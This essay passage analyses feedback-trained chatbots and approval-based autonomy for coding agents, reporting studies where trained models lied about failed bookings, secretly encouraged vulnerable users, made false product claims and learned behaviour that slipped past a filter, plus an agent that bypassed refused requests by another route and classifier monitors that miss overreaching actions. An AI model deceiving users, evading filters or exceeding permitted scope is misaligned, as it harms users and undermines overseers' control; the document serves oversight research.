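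Later work has weakened the reading result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. The model in training received only a short piece of it, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The reward models therefore couldn't reward correctness and the model in training couldn't learn it, so training could only favor plausible answers.

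When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and made other changes, including a switch to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only the setup with the general reward and didn't repeat the human study. They also found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't test how much this affected the result.

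The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training with well-informed annotators. It may be better evidence about approvals from people who can't see what they are approving, because a reward model that isn't given the passage is much like a user asked to approve `setup.py` from its name. For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. Correctness improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

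### Training against simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied training on thumbs-up ratings, with language models playing the users. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when told about it. In training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

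In another setting, simulated users asked for advice about harmful urges, such as a desire to use drugs, and only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Ratings from 2% of users can change the average by at most two percentage points, so a company watching the average could easily miss this behaviour. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it either.

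The researchers designed the simulated users to give exploitable feedback, so the results show what training on such feedback does, but not how common the feedback is. Their attempts to fix the problem are probably more informative. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the data worked better and stopped the chatbot lying about bookings. But the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising.

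In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. On simulated social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, though that increase could look so large because disinformation was rare to begin with.

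In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to recommend products to simulated shoppers who couldn't see all the specifications. A purchase that lacked a required feature scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1 depending on its price. Training on ratings given right after the conversation raised shoppers' satisfaction, but the value they received fell below zero. One trained model told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

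### The case for training on users' reactions

Companies still have reasons to learn from users despite these failures. Cursor mainly argues that the person directing the work is the hardest thing to reproduce in simulated training. Real users bring their own code and goals, so a company doesn't have to guess what they will ask for. Han and colleagues make a similar argument about paid annotators, who follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities.

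Real use can also expose some kinds of cheating quickly. In a simulation, a model that exploits the scoring gets a higher score, and nothing may reveal the exploit. A real user who wanted a file edited and got another question will often complain. Cursor collects most feedback within an hour and treats attempts to game the reward as bug reports. OpenAI's tests missed a fault that vocal users identified within a weekend.

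Those advantages apply mainly to failures that users can see. Training on user approval also carries a risk that paid annotation largely avoids. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer but may know a lot about the user it is talking to, so it can learn how to win approval from particular people.

Negative reactions are probably a safer signal than positive ones. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which fits the general pattern that rejections are more informative than approvals. But negative reactions can also mislead, since the booking chatbot lied because users gave bad ratings to bad news.

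### Safeguards

Waiting for outcomes makes hidden errors more costly to the model. Suppose a share h of the bad items that reviewers miss come to light later, and the company then takes back the reward. Avoiding an error is now worth

c + (1 − c)h.

With c at 13.6% and h at 25%, this is 0.35, about 2.6 times what immediate approval alone provides. Liang and colleagues avoided a long wait by simulating what happened after the purchase and showing it to the simulated shopper before asking for a rating. Value to the shopper then rose during training, along with satisfaction. The simulation has to be independent of what the chatbot told the shopper, because otherwise a false claim about 8K resolution could carry over into the predicted outcome.

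Real outcomes arrive slowly. If Cursor ships a version every five hours, an edit that somebody reverts after three weeks came from a model about 100 versions old, and Cursor warns that training on older models' data makes over-optimisation more likely. It is also hard to tell which step in a long session caused a bad result, as Cursor describes in its notes on Composer 2.5. For a company that retrains this often, slow outcomes may be more useful for checking whether training works than for rewarding individual actions.

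A company also needs at least one measure that plays no part in the reward, such as hidden tests, a blind review by experts, or a test for a known failure like flattery. The filter in Williams and colleagues' experiment didn't qualify, because it selected the training data and the chatbot learned behaviour that got past it. The measure should also differ in kind from the reward, so a second survey of whether users liked the answers wouldn't have helped OpenAI much. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking launches over testers' concerns even when A/B tests look good.

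*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta social chatbot model for conversations with AI characters. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the twelfth version's answers higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate up to that point, but a reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%.

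Meta now treats a large gap between the two as a warning and aims to keep the preference rate below 65%. The rule seems sensible, but it is based mainly on one failure, and Meta judges its success by engagement, which a flattering or manipulative chatbot can also get.

Limiting the weight on approval reduces the damage but may not prevent it. In Han and colleagues' test, even the smaller weight nearly tripled the share of responses containing "bye". They suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, so that charm can't make up for being unhelpful. Nie and colleagues took a more cautious approach, basing their main reward on trained annotators' preferences and using predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversations only to help select training examples. They say it remains an open question how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning.

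A limit on the average weight also doesn't protect a small group of users. If 2% of users reward harmful advice, the model can learn to give them that advice without much effect on anyone else. A company should examine the conversations in which approval rose most, and compare how the model treats different kinds of users who ask for the same thing.

Finally, a company can track the catch rate from one version to the next. Suppose training raises the approval rate from 99.32% to 99.66%. Both explanations below fit:

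| | Before training | Fewer errors | Better-hidden errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 99.32% | 99.66% | 99.66% |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| Bad-item rate | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Bad items approved, per 10,000 | 432 | 216 | 466 |

Only the catch rate differs between the last two columns. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 13.6% to 6.8%, a company needs about 310 planted errors per version. That is far too many for a model that changes every five hours, but a monthly comparison may be practical. A lower catch rate isn't bad in itself, since training may have removed the obvious faults. The number of bad items that people approve is a better guide to whether the model has improved.

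The planted errors should come from the new version's own work. Reusing last year's errors would test whether reviewers can still catch them, but would miss any change in how hard the model's faults are to spot. Someone has to find the current faults first, using hidden tests or a review with more time and information than ordinary users have. Any faults this search misses will also be missing from the test, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high.

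## Deciding how much autonomy a record of approvals justifies

An approval becomes standing permission when a user clicks "don't ask again", writes an allow-rule or switches the prompts off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, a share growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 62% of users had either bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

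Most of the allow-rules are very broad. Five percent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python. A Python program can delete or upload files as easily as it can run a test, so Anthropic considers such a rule essentially equivalent to allowing everything. These two groups make up nearly all of the 49.5%.

### Why an allow-rule can record annoyance

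A user who has stopped reading prompts would approve the same actions with or without an allow-rule, so the rule only saves them time. Fifty prompts a day at ten seconds each take about eight minutes, and one click can end them. The user therefore has a reason to write the rule whatever they think of the agent.

Zhong and colleagues found users who had switched permission prompts off and accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. Anthropic says the software company Gusto adopted an automated check because fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

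Some standing permissions reflect a considered decision. A few of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study gave blanket approval but kept credentials, sensitive code or certain commands off-limits. The approval log can help reviewers tell whether a rule was considered. A narrow rule that follows dozens of slow approvals suggests the user trusted the agent, while a rule allowing any Python command, made on the third prompt of a busy session, suggests the user was annoyed by the prompts.

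A rule that approves actions automatically cuts off the evidence that could show it was a mistake. Actions that match the rule run without anyone deciding on them, so the log gains no new rejections of those actions even if the agent gets worse.

### Systems that learn when to ask

Some systems use past decisions to work out when to ask for approval. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that scores each proposed action with a simple statistical model. The model's 13 inputs include the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, the agent's stated confidence, and the numbers of past approvals and denials. In the paper's demonstration, actions that score above 0.90 run silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 run but appear in a summary, and those below 0.20 wait for the developer's approval.

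The model updates after every decision, and five approvals on a utility file are enough to lower the bar for that file in future sessions. This is very little evidence. Even if the developer catches every fault, five approvals only put the rate of bad items below 45%. If the developer catches only 13.6% of faults, as Anthropic's testers did, the approvals put no upper limit on that rate.

Hedwig also prompts for approval less often if a developer approves at least 90% of requests, although security-sensitive files and the developer's own hard rules still trigger a check. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, so a typical user would qualify. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad requests and never rejects a good one would qualify even if 70% of the requests were bad.

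Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. They wrote 20 decisions for each, trained the model on each set, and ran two small tasks with 11 write operations in total. With the cautious history, Hedwig asked about all four changes that this developer would want to see, according to a language model acting as judge, and about two others. With the permissive history, it asked four times, although by the judge's assessment it didn't need to ask at all.

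This single run tested whether Hedwig followed a preference, not whether the preference was safe. It also didn't test whether careful approvals led to better decisions than quick ones, though Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews changes. In a separate exercise, the permissive developer's record raised the weight on the agent's stated confidence three times as much as the cautious developer's did. A person who approves nearly everything may therefore teach the system to skip asking whenever the agent states high confidence.

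In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether, in hypothetical situations, an assistant should share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel-booking service. Participants could answer yes or no for one occasion, or choose "always share" or "never share". The researchers trained a predictor on the "always" and "never" answers, using each person's earlier choices and those of people who had chosen similarly.

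The predictor matched 85.1% of the choices it wasn't trained on. Always predicting "share" would have matched about 69%, because people chose it that often. On the quarter of requests where the predictor was most confident, it matched 94.4%.

These figures measure agreement with users, and the users were often wrong. When participants mistakenly believed that the assistant needed the data it asked for, they shared it 78.2% of the time, and a predictor that matched their decisions perfectly would share it just as often.

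Leaving out the one-time answers helps somewhat, since it avoids treating a single yes as a lasting preference. But in real use, people may also choose "always" just to stop the questions. Wu and colleagues' participants had to answer a fixed number of questions and had just been asked about privacy, so they probably chose more carefully than people ordinarily do.

Salerno and colleagues' advice not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences therefore applies to both systems. The systems could still learn from past decisions if they weighted each approval by a measured catch rate. At a catch rate of 13.6%, Hedwig's five approvals would together count as about 0.7 of a perfectly checked one. Rejections could keep more of their weight.

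### Anthropic's classifier

Instead of relying on a user's past approvals, Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model, called the classifier, as an automated check. The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's proposed actions and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the output of tools because it might contain hostile instructions.

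Some actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically approves file reads and most edits inside the project, and it still applies narrow allow-rules, such as one for running a project's tests. It suspends broad rules, like those for Python, while auto mode is on.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter blocked. Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show that the second stage greatly reduces needless blocks but misses more overreaching actions:

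| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% rate is based on only 52 overreaching actions, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The rates also describe an older version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Anthropic's documentation now lists Sonnet 5 as the default classifier model.

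In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but read the user's earlier consent too broadly. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as covering a similar later one, which is the same mistake as turning a single click into a standing rule. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

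According to Claude Code's documentation, a user who wants to clear a blocked action has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the target branch of a force-push. The approval normally covers only that action. Users can also state limits, such as "don't push", but the classifier can lose these when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so a written deny rule is safer.

Claude Code's auto mode has been the default on some plans since August 2026. In newer versions, it is the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code, though organisations can turn it off. Other companies are making similar changes. Cursor reports that its classifier interrupts the user in about 7% of chats, which shows that the classifier is convenient but not how many bad actions it misses.

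An independent test found much higher error rates on vague requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three agents jobs such as deleting old experiment files, often without saying whose files they could delete. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the intended scope and blocked 19 of 52 that stayed within it. At those rates, its approval raises the odds that an action is in scope by only about 20%. The checks in OpenAI's Codex approved 93% of its agent's out-of-scope actions, and those in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 80%.

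These rates partly reflect how the test defined an error. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's classifier missed 8% of the out-of-scope ones and wrongly blocked 2% of the others, so an approval multiplied the odds that an action was in scope by about 12. The sample is small, and without the rule the classifier missed between 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions, depending on the run. But the improvement is large, and the other two products improved too.

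The classifier also can't stop actions it never reviews. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an earlier outside test in which 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope.

### When to keep human approval

For routine work, the case for replacing prompts with a classifier is strong. The classifier blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did, and its catch rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Many users also don't review actions carefully, so removing the prompts loses little. For the quarter of sessions that began with prompts off, even a classifier that misses 17% of overreaching actions is a big improvement.

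High-stakes actions are different, because a person may know things that nobody has told the agent. For example, the owner of a database may know that another team needs the old records tomorrow, but a classifier that reads only the conversation and the commands has no access to that information. Anthropic says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and still recommends that users review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

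This is a reason to keep human approval only if the reviewer has the relevant knowledge and enough time to use it. Choosing to be asked isn't enough. In Yan's study, people approved most of the overreaching actions that their own rules sent to them for review.

Products don't yet make it easy to choose a sensible middle course. According to Salerno and colleagues, users of commercial products must often choose between burdensome manual approvals and automated decisions that they can't inspect or control very well. Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

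### A procedure for granting permission

A company can use its record of approvals to set a limited permission as follows:

1. Define the class of action by what it can affect. "Run this project's tests" is a reasonable class, but "run Python" isn't, because it covers almost anything. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing service where agents can edit a user's workflow and data folders freely. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, where a change could alter their own permissions, and before submitting any workflow.
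2. Count only approvals with a measured catch rate, and multiply their number by that rate. Use the catch rate for the most damaging kind of fault, and take the lower end of its interval. Leave out actions that an allow-rule approved.
3. Bound the bad-item rate. If reviewers found no bad items, the 95% upper bound is about 3 divided by the total from step 2. If they found one, replace the 3 with 4.7, and if they found two, with 6.3.
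4. Multiply the bound by the worst plausible loss from one bad action, then compare the result with the cost of reviewing. If the company couldn't survive the loss, it should keep asking however small the average is.
5. Set an expiry date and a maximum number of actions. Keep reviewing a random sample in the meantime, since the permission otherwise ends the supply of evidence.
6. Reset the count after a model change. The old approvals came from a model that may have made different mistakes. A major change to the agent's tools or instructions is also a good reason to reset.

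The last step is difficult for a product that changes often. Ordinary approvals would never add up to a useful record for a model that changes every five hours. Its users could limit standing permission to actions that are easy to undo, or the company could test each version on a fixed set of tasks before release. A classifier's error rates also need measuring again when its model changes.

Withdrawing a permission can be harder than it looks. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents, notes that removing one permission may leave the same access open through an overlapping one. Claude Code's broad allow-rules likewise take effect again when a user leaves auto mode, so anyone who no longer wants them has to delete them. Hedwig usefully lets a developer withdraw trust for one topic, such as changes to a public interface, without erasing everything else it has learned.

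Blocking a single command may not be enough either. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits. A withdrawal should therefore specify the effect to prevent, such as any deletion of shared files.

### The same record for two kinds of deletion

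Suppose an agent deletes two classes of data, files that have a backup and experiment results that don't. For each class, reviewers have approved 1,000 requests and found no bad ones. They also caught 100 of 200 planted errors in each class, so the estimated catch rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 57%.

At the lower end, the 1,000 approvals count as 430, and the bad-item rate is below about 0.7%, assuming the reviews are independent and the planted errors are as easy to catch as real ones. Restoring a file from backup takes half an hour and costs $30, while repeating a lost experiment costs $20,000. A review costs $1 and catches half of the bad requests.

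| | Files with a backup | Results without a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the bad-item rate | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Worst plausible loss from one bad deletion | $30 | $20,000 |
| Average loss per unreviewed deletion, at the bound | $0.21 | $140 |
| Average saving from a $1 review, at the bound | About $0.10 | $70 |
| Decision | Stop asking, with an expiry | Keep asking |

If the company is willing to risk an average loss of $100 before it reviews the permission again, it can allow about 475 deletions of backed-up files. It might also end the permission after 90 days or when the model changes, whichever comes first.

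More approvals are unlikely to justify the same freedom for the experiment results. A $1 review is worth its cost unless fewer than 0.01% of the results are bad, and showing a rate that low would take about 70,000 approvals without a bad result.

A classifier that stops 83% of the bad deletions would cut the average loss at the bound from $140 to about $24 per request. A reviewer who catches half of the rest saves about $12 more, so a $1 review is still worthwhile. But a reviewer who catches only 5% of what the classifier misses, as Anthropic's testers did, saves about $1.20, hardly more than the review costs. With the classifier in place, human approval is clearly worth keeping here only if the reviewer examines the request carefully.

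The company could instead make the deletion reversible by having the agent move the results to a folder that keeps them for 30 days. A mistake caught in time would then cost about $30 instead of $20,000. The company could stop asking for approval of these moves, on the same terms as for files with a backup, as long as the agent can't empty the folder and somebody checks it before the 30 days are up.
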